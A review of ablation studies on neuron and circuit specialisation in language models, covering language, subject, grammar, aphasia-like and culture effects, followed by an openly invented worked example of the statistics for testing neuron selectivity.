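Tasks in a domain often share a format, which is a harder problem. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, in which the model sees two solved examples and then completes a third. Three language tasks test agreement between words like "this" or "those" and a noun, and four kinds of sum each appear once in digits and once in words. Neurons that help the model follow a template could therefore be mistaken for neurons that reason about physics.

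Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording explained which tasks shared neurons. Wording did not fully explain the sharing, but the link between domain and shared neurons was much weaker after they allowed for similarity between whole sentences (a standardised coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after allowing for three simpler measures). They also ran the search on GPT-2, a small model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, and found little grouping among the reasoning domains. That counts against an explanation based only on the prompts, though a more capable model might share neurons for following a template that GPT-2 can't follow. Both checks compared lists of neurons, not drops in accuracy. Three social tasks also use the format with two solved examples, so comparing their ablation results with those for the seven physical tasks could help separate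 the effects of format and domain.

### Languages and code

Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons selective for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in three smaller models. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation in each domain, then divided each average by the sum of all four to get that domain's share. A neuron that averages 6 on Chinese and 1 on each of the others has a Chinese share of 6/9, or 67%. They set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those harms performance in every domain. They then zeroed the 2% with the highest share for one domain and compared the resulting loss with the loss from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

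| Model | Extra rise in loss on the group's own domain (nats) | Extra rise on the other three (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

These averages over the four groups are strong evidence of selectivity. The paper also reports ratios from 37:1 to more than 500:1, but these are less useful because two of the three off-target averages are negative. The 37 comes from dividing 2.19 by 0.060 and ignoring the sign.

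The test used 96 passages of 512 tokens for each domain, or about 49,000 tokens, and a single set of random neurons. Armstrong and colleagues do not describe using separate texts to find the neurons and to test them. Overfitting could hardly produce a rise of several nats, but it could make the groups look somewhat more selective than they are. The English text came from Wikipedia articles and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translated text, so some of the neurons may respond to the kind of text rather than to the language.

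Damage was larger in the larger models, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to scale. But the three models came from three companies and also differ in design and training data, so comparing them can't establish that scale was the cause.

They also found that the groups for different domains had almost no neurons in common. The selection method nearly guarantees this, since a neuron with a high share for Chinese must have low shares for the other domains. They concluded that the groups for academic subjects were not specialised, although those groups also barely overlapped.

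### Were the results for academic subjects flat?

Armstrong and colleagues used the same procedure to test for specialisation in academic subjects, with about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English. They divided the questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They found no neuron with a share above 60% for any subject, and describe the damage matrices as flat.

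The averages don't fit that description. Ablating a subject's group of neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points more than ablating random neurons did, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 3.1 to 7.6 points more. (The paper gives these drops as 0.121 to 0.181 and 0.031 to 0.076 "accuracy points", which must be fractions of 1, because as percentage points they would amount to less than one question per subject.) In every model, the drop on the group's own subject was therefore at least 4.5 points larger than the drop on the others, and at least 1.6 times as large.

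The paper also states that this ratio never exceeded 2.4, which is inconsistent with its other figures. In the model where the off-target drop was 3.1 points, the ratio must be at least 12.1/3.1, or 3.9.

The averages are also hard to reconcile with what Armstrong and colleagues report for each group. They say that three of the groups did about as much damage to other subjects as to their own, and that the elementary-science group harmed performance on every subject. The gap between the averages is at least 4.5 points. If the first three groups added nothing to it, ablating the elementary-science group would have to lower accuracy on elementary science by at least 18 points more than on the other subjects, which would make that group selective. At least one of the four groups must therefore be selective.

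It would be fairer to describe the subject groups as moderately selective, with general damage, than as "flat", but they aren't strongly specialised. Ablating them did a good deal of damage outside their own subjects, and the paper doesn't mention using separate questions to find and test the neurons. The accuracy drop for any one subject is also uncertain, because most subjects had roughly 200 questions. If an ablation changed a quarter of the answers, the standard error of the drop would be about 3.4 percentage points.

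The contrast with languages also looks sharper than it is because the tests use different scores. Loss can rise without limit, but accuracy can't fall far below chance. A model that gets 60% of four-option questions right can lose only about 35 points before it reaches chance, so the ratio of target drop to off-target drop could reach several hundred only if the off-target drop was close to zero.

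### Mathematics without the code neurons

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the language and code groups on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of math word problems in English. The table shows the percentage each model solved.

| Neurons ablated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
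| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Ablating the code neurons lowered the score by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons did. In every model, that gap was at least three standard errors, even without accounting for the use of the same problems each time. Ablating the other groups had less effect, though the effect was not always small. In Llama, ablating the English neurons lowered the score by 13.3 points more than random ablation did, and ablating the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.0 points more.

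Qwen solved 54 problems with random neurons ablated and 46 with none ablated. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling error, which is plausible with 150 problems. But using the higher score as the baseline makes the effect of ablating Qwen's code neurons look larger, so they are wrong to call the Qwen results conservative. The drop is 17.3 points from the random ablation and 12.0 from the intact model. For Llama and Mistral, the random comparison does reduce the estimate, from 32.0 points to 24.0 for Llama and from 22.7 to 16.0 for Mistral.

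The result also shows that the code neurons look almost perfectly selective in the damage matrices for languages and code because those matrices have no column for mathematics. A fifth column for mathematics would show substantial off-target damage. "Formal reasoning neurons" might be a better name, since Han and colleagues also found that mathematical and programming tasks share neurons.

### Grammar tasks that share few connections

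Hanna and colleagues looked for sharing between tasks in a different way. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement and plurals, with five about using it, such as tracking objects or recalling capital cities. They call these formal and functional tasks. ("Formal" here has nothing to do with formal reasoning. They count comparing two numbers as a functional task.)

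For each task, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit, which is a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough to do the task. They tested it by giving every connection outside the circuit its value from a matched prompt with a different answer. If $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\varnothing$ its score when everything has the wrong values and $m_C$ its score when only the circuit has the right ones, then

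$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Each circuit was the smallest that reached a score of 0.85. On average, the agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections, and the largest circuit, for remembering the colours of objects, contained 3.00%.

The formal circuits overlapped little, though they should overlap heavily if models had one system for the form of language. The number of connections in both circuits, divided by the number in at least one, had a median of 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the whole agreement circuit lay inside the circuit for colours, the overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24.

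Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and circuits for functional tasks had a median of 0.14 on other functional tasks. Across the two kinds, the median was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, all five formal tasks fell into one group.

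The two measures can differ because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends more on the connections that most affect performance. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11, even if those 20 account for most of each circuit's performance. But a median faithfulness of 0.11 is still low, because it means a typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, compared with at least 85% on its own task.

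Every circuit included all the feed-forward blocks. This might suggest that the feed-forward part of the model is unspecialised, but a block contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks could use different ones. Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison with much smaller units and found low overlap between nearly all tasks, though the circuits for formal tasks still worked better on one another than on functional tasks. (They call these units neurons, but they are entries in the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not values inside the blocks.)

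### Damage that resembles aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, and its symptoms vary from patient to patient. Two studies from 2026 tested whether damage to different parts of a language model also produces different symptoms.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, took five models with about a billion parameters and zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. They used another language model to check the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after damage to feed-forward blocks and in 56.8% after damage to attention blocks. Feed-forward damage led to somewhat more vague and formulaic text, while attention damage led to more problems with fluency and word sounds (judged from spelling).

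These differences were reliable but small. The distance between the two kinds of damage, each treated as a list of symptom rates, was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when all the weights in a matrix were set to zero. The symptoms also differed from those of people with aphasia. The damaged models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of answers and had trouble finding words in 0.3%, while the rates for people were 10.9% and 22.2%.

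*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal produces a particular type of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia speech is fragmentary, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They ranked heads by how much removing each one made the answer resemble the chosen type, removed heads until the classifier gave that type a probability above 0.5, and then restored any that didn't need to be removed.

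Across 11 models, a search for heads to remove produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 attempts and Wernicke-like answers in 17 of 22. When the damaged models received other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The search had found heads whose loss gave the right symptoms in one particular answer, because it chose and tested them on the same data.

The damage did lower performance on other tests. On a test of comprehension and repetition, the damaged models typically got 4 of 15 items right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. On two subjects from a general knowledge exam, the log probability of the right answer fell by a median of 0.89 nats, which makes that answer about 2.4 times less probable. The sets of heads for the two types also overlapped by a median of 54% of the smaller set, about three times the overlap expected by chance.

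The paper concludes that its search isolated circuits for distinct language functions, but the results on new prompts support only the weaker claim that losing these heads harms language in general. A separate experiment gave better evidence that models represent the two types differently. When the researchers added the average difference between patients' and healthy speakers' activations to an intact model, the classifier assigned 67 of 153 answers to new prompts to the intended type. This shows what the model can be made to produce, but it doesn't identify which parts the model needs.

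### Culture or language

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests whether models have neurons for particular cultures as well as for languages. The researchers collected proverbs, survey statements, literature and other texts for six cultures. In each of four models, they found the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in a few cultures. They then removed from each culture's group any neurons that a similar search using Wikipedia text had linked to that culture's language. The remaining "pure" culture neurons made up 56.7% of the culture neurons on average.

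In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the pure culture neurons raised perplexity 76.3% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. It had little effect on other cultures' texts, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The test used 100,000 tokens for each culture, taken from texts that were not used to find the neurons.

The design shows that the groups are selective, but not that they are selective for culture. Each culture's texts were in its own language, so a group that appears specialised for Danish culture might be specialised for the Danish language. Subtracting the language neurons only partly solves this, because a neuron that responds to Danish but narrowly misses the 1% cut in the Wikipedia search still counts as a pure culture neuron. Some of the neurons may also respond to style, since proverbs and survey statements are written differently from an encyclopedia.

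The main results include perplexity only on the cultural texts. Adding two columns to the damage matrix, one for English texts about Danish customs and one for Danish texts about a subject such as chemistry, would help to show whether the pure Danish neurons serve the culture or the language. Ablating them should harm the English texts more if they serve the culture, and the Danish texts more if they serve the language.

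### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Han and colleagues describe broad domains, but the neurons for two tasks in one of those domains had an average overlap of only 12.9%, so their result conflicts less than it seems to with the low overlap that Hanna and colleagues found. Two lists of equal length with that overlap share about 23% of their neurons. Ablating the neurons on one task's list still lowered accuracy on the other task by an average of 25.9 points. Two tasks can therefore depend substantially on the same neurons even when their lists mostly differ. Across domains the overlap was 3.0%, well below the 11% that Hanna and colleagues found between formal and functional tasks.

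The measured specialisation may also depend on which units are ablated. In the smallest model that Han and colleagues tested, the neurons for one task averaged about 33 per layer, out of 32,768. Roll and colleagues damaged a whole matrix in a layer, which would affect the neurons for every task together. The small differences they found between feed-forward and attention damage are therefore compatible with strong specialisation among individual neurons. Li and Subramani's comparison of circuits also suggests that the choice of unit matters, since sets of neurons were more specialised than sets of heads and blocks.

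The way researchers select neurons probably explains part of the disagreement about subjects and reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over whole questions, without the answer options. Two questions in English, one on physics and one on history, share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so few neurons will differ much in average activity between them. Han and colleagues instead looked for neurons that changed the answer at the point where the model gave it. That method can find a neuron that is active on every question but affects the answer to only some.

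Whether neurons chosen by activity appear important can also depend on the score. Le and Li ablated such neurons and saw hardly any change on multiple-choice tests, whereas Armstrong and colleagues and the culture study found clear rises in loss or perplexity. Loss and perplexity depend on every token, so they also rise when a model gets worse at spelling, word choice or grammar, which may not affect its choice among four options. The studies used different models and groups of neurons, so the score may not be the only reason their results differ.

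Differences in method can't account for the results for languages and code, where the effects are large, appear in three models and barely extend to the other languages. It is less clear how far models separate kinds of reasoning within one language. Han and colleagues tested much larger models than Armstrong and colleagues did, with different tasks, a different way of choosing neurons and a harsher replacement for their activations, so nobody can tell from the two studies which of these explains the different results. Testing both ways of choosing neurons on the same model and questions, with mean ablation each time, would show whether the choice of neurons is the main reason the results differ.

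## A fair test worked through from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that 40 neurons in a language model are specialised for subject-verb agreement. This example and its results are invented, and separate from the earlier example of group A. The researcher has a test set of 5,000 minimal pairs, 200 for each of 25 points of grammar. The 200 agreement pairs are the target examples and the other 4,800 are off-target, so the target share is 4%.

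### What the researcher fixes in advance

The researcher writes down these decisions before running any ablation on the test set.

| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model needs the 40 neurons for agreement and hardly needs them for other grammar | Results can contradict it |
| Target examples | Every test pair that differs only in the number of the subject, even if the intact model gets it wrong | The rule ignores both the neurons' activity and the damage |
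| Data for finding the neurons | 400 other agreement pairs, with different nouns and verbs | The search can't fit quirks of the test pairs |
| Ablation | Set each neuron to its mean over those 400 pairs | Half the sentences are singular and half plural, so the mean favours neither verb |
| Smallest target drop that matters | 10 points | After a smaller loss, the model would still handle agreement nearly as well as before |
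| Largest off-target drop allowed | 2 points | This is a fifth of the smallest target drop that matters |
| Random control | 200 sets of 40 neurons, matched by layer and by the size of the change | This is enough for testing ten groups |
| Second group | 40 neurons for reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" | It should produce the opposite pattern of damage |
| Groups to test | Ten, for ten of the points of grammar | The correction for multiple tests depends on this number |

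The two limits, 10 points and 2 points, are judgements, and another researcher might choose differently. Choosing them before seeing the results matters most. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) shows one way to derive a limit. The researchers tested whether improving the text that a question-answering system searches also improved its retrieval. Their judges had scored the improved text 0.18 to 0.22 points higher on a scale with a range of 4 points. The researchers divided the smaller gain by 4 and registered the result, 0.045, as the largest change in retrieval accuracy that they would treat as no change. The larger gain would have given a wider limit, which is easier to satisfy.

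### How many pairs the test needs

Let $a$ be the share of pairs that the ablation changes from right to wrong, and $g$ the share it changes from wrong to right. The drop is $a - g$. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) similarly writes the difference between two methods tried on the same problems as fixes minus breaks, divided by the number of problems.

To get the standard error, count a lost answer as 1, a gained answer as −1 and no change as 0. The square of each change is 1 for every pair that changed, so the squares average $a + g$. The variance is that average minus the square of the mean:

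$$\text{drop} = a - g \qquad V = a + g - (a-g)^2 \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{V/n}$$

The selectivity contrast compares two separate sets of pairs, so their variances add:

$$\text{standard error of the contrast} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{target}}}{n_{\text{target}}} + \frac{V_{\text{off-target}}}{n_{\text{off-target}}}}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 10 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the researcher needs a standard error of at most 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points. With 4,800 off-target pairs, nearly all of the error comes from the target pairs. The number of target pairs required depends on how many answers change in each direction, which the researcher has to guess or estimate from a pilot. Here are three guesses that all give a target drop of 11 points, assuming an off-target drop of 1:

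| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Target pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0% | 78 |
| 15% | 4% | 141 |
| 21% | 10% | 236 |

The researcher thinks the middle row is the most likely. With 200 target pairs, the chance of detecting the contrast would be about 91% for that row and 73% for the last row.

The off-target pairs are used to show that the off-target drop is below 2 points. If the true drop is 1 point, the researcher needs about 3,100 pairs for an 80% chance of showing this. With 4,800, the chance is about 93%.

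### The three drops

The researcher ablates the 40 neurons and scores every pair again.

| Pairs | Number | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 176 | 116 | 68 (34%) | 8 (4%) | 30 | 3.8 |
| Off-target | 4,800 | 4,224 | 4,176 | 144 (3%) | 96 (2%) | 1 | 0.32 |
| All | 5,000 | 4,400 | 4,292 | 212 (4.24%) | 104 (2.08%) | 2.16 | 0.35 |

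For the target pairs, $V = 0.34 + 0.04 - 0.30^2 = 0.29$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.29/200} \approx 0.038$, or 3.8 points. For the off-target pairs, $V = 0.03 + 0.02 - 0.01^2 = 0.0499$. For the whole test set, $V = 0.0424 + 0.0208 - 0.0216^2 \approx 0.0627$.

The 95% interval for the target drop is 30 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or 22.5 to 37.5 points. The whole interval is above 10 points, so the drop is large enough to matter. The overall drop is also clearly above zero, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.9 points, but this is not evidence of selectivity.

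The standard errors are this small because the researcher compared the same pairs before and after. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra data. If the researcher had treated the two off-target scores as coming from different pairs, the standard error would have been 0.67 points instead of 0.32. Reducing it to 0.32 would have taken more than four times as many pairs.

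### Testing the contrast

The selectivity contrast is 30 − 1 = 29 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{3.81^2 + 0.32^2} = 3.82 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is therefore 21.5 to 36.5 points. Since both kinds of pair started at 88% and the target score ended far lower, this difference doesn't depend on the scale.

A tempting shortcut is to test each drop separately and claim selectivity if the target drop is significant and the off-target drop is not. Suppose a smaller study had 200 pairs of each kind:

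| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 11% | 5% | 6 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Off-target | 8% | 4% | 4 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | | | 2 | 3.7 | 0.59 |

The drop on target examples is statistically significant and the drop on other examples isn't, but the two drops are nearly the same size, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

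This mistake is common in neuroscience. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers could have made the mistake. In 78 of those they tested the difference correctly, and in 79 they made the mistake at least once. One typical example in the review is an invented study in which damage to one brain area significantly affects spatial memory, damage to two neighbouring areas does not, and the researchers conclude that the first area has a specific role. In about a third of the faulty articles, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have supported the claim anyway.

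The shortcut can also hide real selectivity. In the main example, the off-target drop of 1 point is also significant (p = 0.002), because 4,800 pairs are enough to detect slight damage. Anyone who looked only at significance might conclude that the neurons weren't selective, although the target drop is 30 times as large.

The interval assumes that the pairs are independent, which is why the researcher gave each one its own nouns and verb. Suppose instead that the 200 target pairs came from 50 templates, with four pairs each, and that the changes on pairs from the same template had a correlation of 0.2. Miller's formula for related questions would multiply the variance by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The standard error of the target drop would rise to 4.8 points, and the interval for the contrast would widen to 19.5–38.5.

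Given how noisy the data turned out to be, detecting a contrast of 10 points, the original aim, would have taken 230 target pairs. The 200 pairs used could reliably detect a contrast of 10.7 points or more, which is slightly short of that aim but far more than enough for a contrast of 29 points.

### Showing that the off-target damage is small

The claim is also that the model hardly needs these neurons for other grammar. A non-significant off-target drop wouldn't establish this, because a test with too few pairs will miss real damage. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this only on a non-significant result.

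No test can show that a drop is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against a drop of 2 points and one against a gain of 2 points. If both are significant at the 5% level, the true change is probably between those limits. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between them. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.)

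Here the interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 0.32, or 0.5 to 1.5 points. The test against a drop of 2 gives $z$ = (1 − 2)/0.32 = −3.1 and a p-value of 0.001, and the test against a gain of 2 gives an even smaller p-value. The off-target drop is therefore real but smaller than the researcher's limit.

Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, depending on whether an effect differs from zero and whether it is small enough to ignore. Applied to off-target drops, they look like this:

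| Off-target pairs | Drop (points) | 90% interval | Significantly above zero? | Shown to be within 2 points? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | No | Yes | No damage that matters |
| 4,800 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Real damage, but too little to matter |
| 4,800 | 3 | 2.4 to 3.6 | Yes | No | Too much damage |
| 200 | 1 | −1.6 to 3.6 | No | No | Undecided |

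The second and fourth rows have the same drop. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, shows the same thing with an experiment on whether carrying heavy boxes changes people's mood. A difference of 0.32 on the mood scale is inconclusive with 15 people in each group. With 200 in each group and the same averages, that difference is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the half point the researchers cared about.

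The conclusion depends on the limit. If the researcher had chosen 1.5 points, the test would have narrowly failed, because the upper end of the interval is 1.53. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a real example from comparing the loss of language models with different internal routing. Five of 10 pairs of models counted as equivalent with a limit of 0.02, and all 10 did with a limit of 0.03. A researcher who chose the limit after seeing the data could have reported either result.

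The equivalence finding is also the part of the verdict most likely to be wrong if the noise has been underestimated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If the researcher's standard errors were 60% too small, the true ones would be two and a half times as large. The 95% interval for the contrast would then be 10 to 48 points, still well above zero, but the 90% interval for the off-target drop would be −0.3 to 2.3 points, so the researcher could no longer rule out a drop of more than 2 points.

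The off-target result is an average over 24 grammatical phenomena, so the researcher also looks at each one. The largest single drop is 4 points, which is about what chance would produce among 24 sets of 200 pairs if the true drop were 1 point on every set. But 200 pairs are too few to show that the drop on any particular phenomenon is within the limit. The claim therefore covers other grammar only on average, and it doesn't cover arithmetic or translation, which the researcher never tested.

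### The random sets and the second group

Across the 200 matched random sets, the median target drop is 1 point. The largest is 11, from a set that also lowered the off-target score by 9, presumably because it contained a neuron that the whole model relies on. None reaches 30, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or 0.005.

The researcher then ablates the 40 reflexive neurons and scores the same pairs.

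| Neurons ablated | Drop on 200 agreement pairs | Drop on 200 reflexive pairs | Drop on the other 4,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement group | 30 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reflexive group | 2 | 24 | 1.2 |

To compare the two groups on agreement, the researcher counts the pairs that the model got right under only one of the two ablations. The model got 62 pairs right only with the reflexive group ablated and 6 right only with the agreement group ablated. The difference is 56 out of 200, or 28 points, with a 95% interval of 21 to 35. On the reflexive pairs, ablating the reflexive group lowers accuracy by 22.5 points more than ablating the agreement group, with an interval of 16 to 29. On each kind of pair, ablating the matching group therefore does clearly more harm than ablating the other, which makes this a convincing double dissociation.

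### Correcting for ten groups

The researcher planned to test ten groups, so the p-values need a Holm correction. This multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next smallest by 9 and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

Suppose four of the ten groups, including those for agreement and reflexives, do more damage than all 200 random sets, so each has a p-value of 1/201. Multiplying the first p-value by 10 gives 10/201, or 0.0498, and the other three take the same value. Two random sets did at least as much damage as the fifth group, so its p-value is 3/201. Multiplying that by 6 gives 0.09, so the fifth group fails.

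The four groups pass with almost nothing to spare because 200 random sets are only just enough. Since the smallest possible p-value with $m$ sets is $1/(m+1)$, testing $K$ groups at the 5% level requires

$$m \geq 20K - 1$$

That is 199 sets for ten groups and 499 for 25.

Calculating the p-value as 0/200 to get round this limit would be a mistake, because the result is zero and stays zero however many tests the researcher corrects for. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example from genetics. If someone tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. With ten groups and 200 random sets, the chance of at least one such false zero is about 5%.

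The correction has to cover every group the researcher tested, including those left out of the final paper. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed a published ranking of nine language models on a general knowledge exam. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbouring models but implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant.

Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim, which can be too strict for a survey of many groups. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of claims that are false. It adjusts the fifth group's p-value to 3/201 × 10/5, or about 0.03, so the group passes. The researcher should choose between the two methods before seeing the p-values.

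Testing a single claim about all the groups together avoids the problem. Wilam found that for 14 of 16 Python constructs, ablating the group raised the loss by more than ablating the average random set did, which would be unlikely if each construct had an even chance of going either way (p = 0.002). Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels of their tasks to see how often chance produced as large a difference between within-domain and cross-domain results. Tests like these can show that groups chosen in a certain way tend to be specialised, but not which groups are.

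### The verdict, and three results that would change it

All the conditions hold, so the researcher can claim that this model needs the 40 neurons for subject-verb agreement and that removing them does little harm, on average, to its performance on other grammar. Three changes to the data would lead to different conclusions.

In the first, the ablation does broad damage. The target results stay the same, but 30% of off-target answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right. The off-target drop is therefore 26 points, far above the limit of 2, and the overall drop is 26.16 points. The contrast shrinks to 4 points, with an interval of −4 to 12. Agreement still depends on these neurons, but so does the rest of the model's grammar, so the researcher has to give up the claim of specialisation.

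In the second case, the three drops are the same as at first, but the random sets harm agreement much more. Their median target drop is 27 points, and 84 of the 200 lower the target score by at least 30 points. The p-value is 85/201, or 0.42. The contrast of 29 points is as significant as before, because ablating these neurons still harms agreement more than other grammar. But ablating other neurons of similar size in the same layers harms agreement about as much. The result is evidence that agreement is easy to disrupt, and it gives no reason to think that the 40 neurons have a special role.

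In the third case, nine target answers go from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by 1 point, with a 95% interval of −3 to 5. The researcher can rule out a drop of 10 points, and so can claim that the model can get agreement right without these neurons. This doesn't show that the neurons play no part in agreement, because other neurons may duplicate their work or take it over.

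To check this, the researcher ablates the next 40 neurons in the original ranking. Ablating these alone lowers the target score by 1.5 points, but ablating all 80 lowers it by 28 points and the off-target score by only 1.3. This suggests that the two sets of 40 can replace each other. Because the researcher thought of the larger group only after seeing the first result, they need to test it on new pairs and compare it with new random sets of 80 neurons before using it to support a claim.

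A null result can also mean that the researcher defined the group wrongly. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in Llama-3.1-8B for neurons whose activity distinguishes one language from six others. Ablating the neurons found for Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01. But the activity of another 232 neurons distinguished Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages, and ablating those raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The model did have neurons that mattered for Chinese, but most of them also mattered for Japanese.

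### What to report

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a results table that is a good model to follow. Each row gives the scores before and after a change of prompt, the number of answers that changed in each direction, the difference with its interval, and the p-value before and after correction. It also marks whether the researchers had planned the comparison. In one row, a model rejected 15 of 20 flawed cases with one prompt and 18 with another. The interval for the difference runs from −7 to +37 points, so 20 cases are too few to tell whether the change of prompt helped.

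For the ablation of the agreement group, the report would contain:

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Choices made in advance | The table of decisions, with any later changes marked |
| Target answers lost and gained | 68 and 8 of 200 |
| Off-target answers lost and gained | 144 and 96 of 4,800 |
| Target drop | 30 points (95% interval 22.5 to 37.5) |
| Off-target drop | 1 point (90% interval 0.5 to 1.5, limit 2) |
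| Overall drop | 2.16 points (95% interval 1.5 to 2.9) |
| Contrast | 29 points (95% interval 21.5 to 36.5) |
| Random sets | 200, largest target drop 11 points, p = 0.005 |
| Correction | Ten groups, corrected p = 0.0498 |

With the limits of 10 and 2 points, the main patterns permit these claims. "Above" and "below" mean that the whole interval is on that side of the limit.

| Target drop | Off-target drop | Compared with random sets | Permitted claim |
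|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Below 2 | Larger target drop | The model needs the group for the target and hardly needs it for the other examples tested |
| Above 10 | Above 2, contrast above zero | Larger target drop | The model needs the group more for the target, but also needs it elsewhere |
| Above 10 | Above 2, contrast unclear | Larger target drop | The model needs the group, with no evidence that it is specialised |
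| Above 10 | Below 2 | Similar target drop | The target examples are easy to disrupt |
| Below 10 | Below 2 | Similar target drop | The model can do without this group on its own |
| Interval includes 10 | Any | Any | None yet about whether the target drop is large enough to matter |
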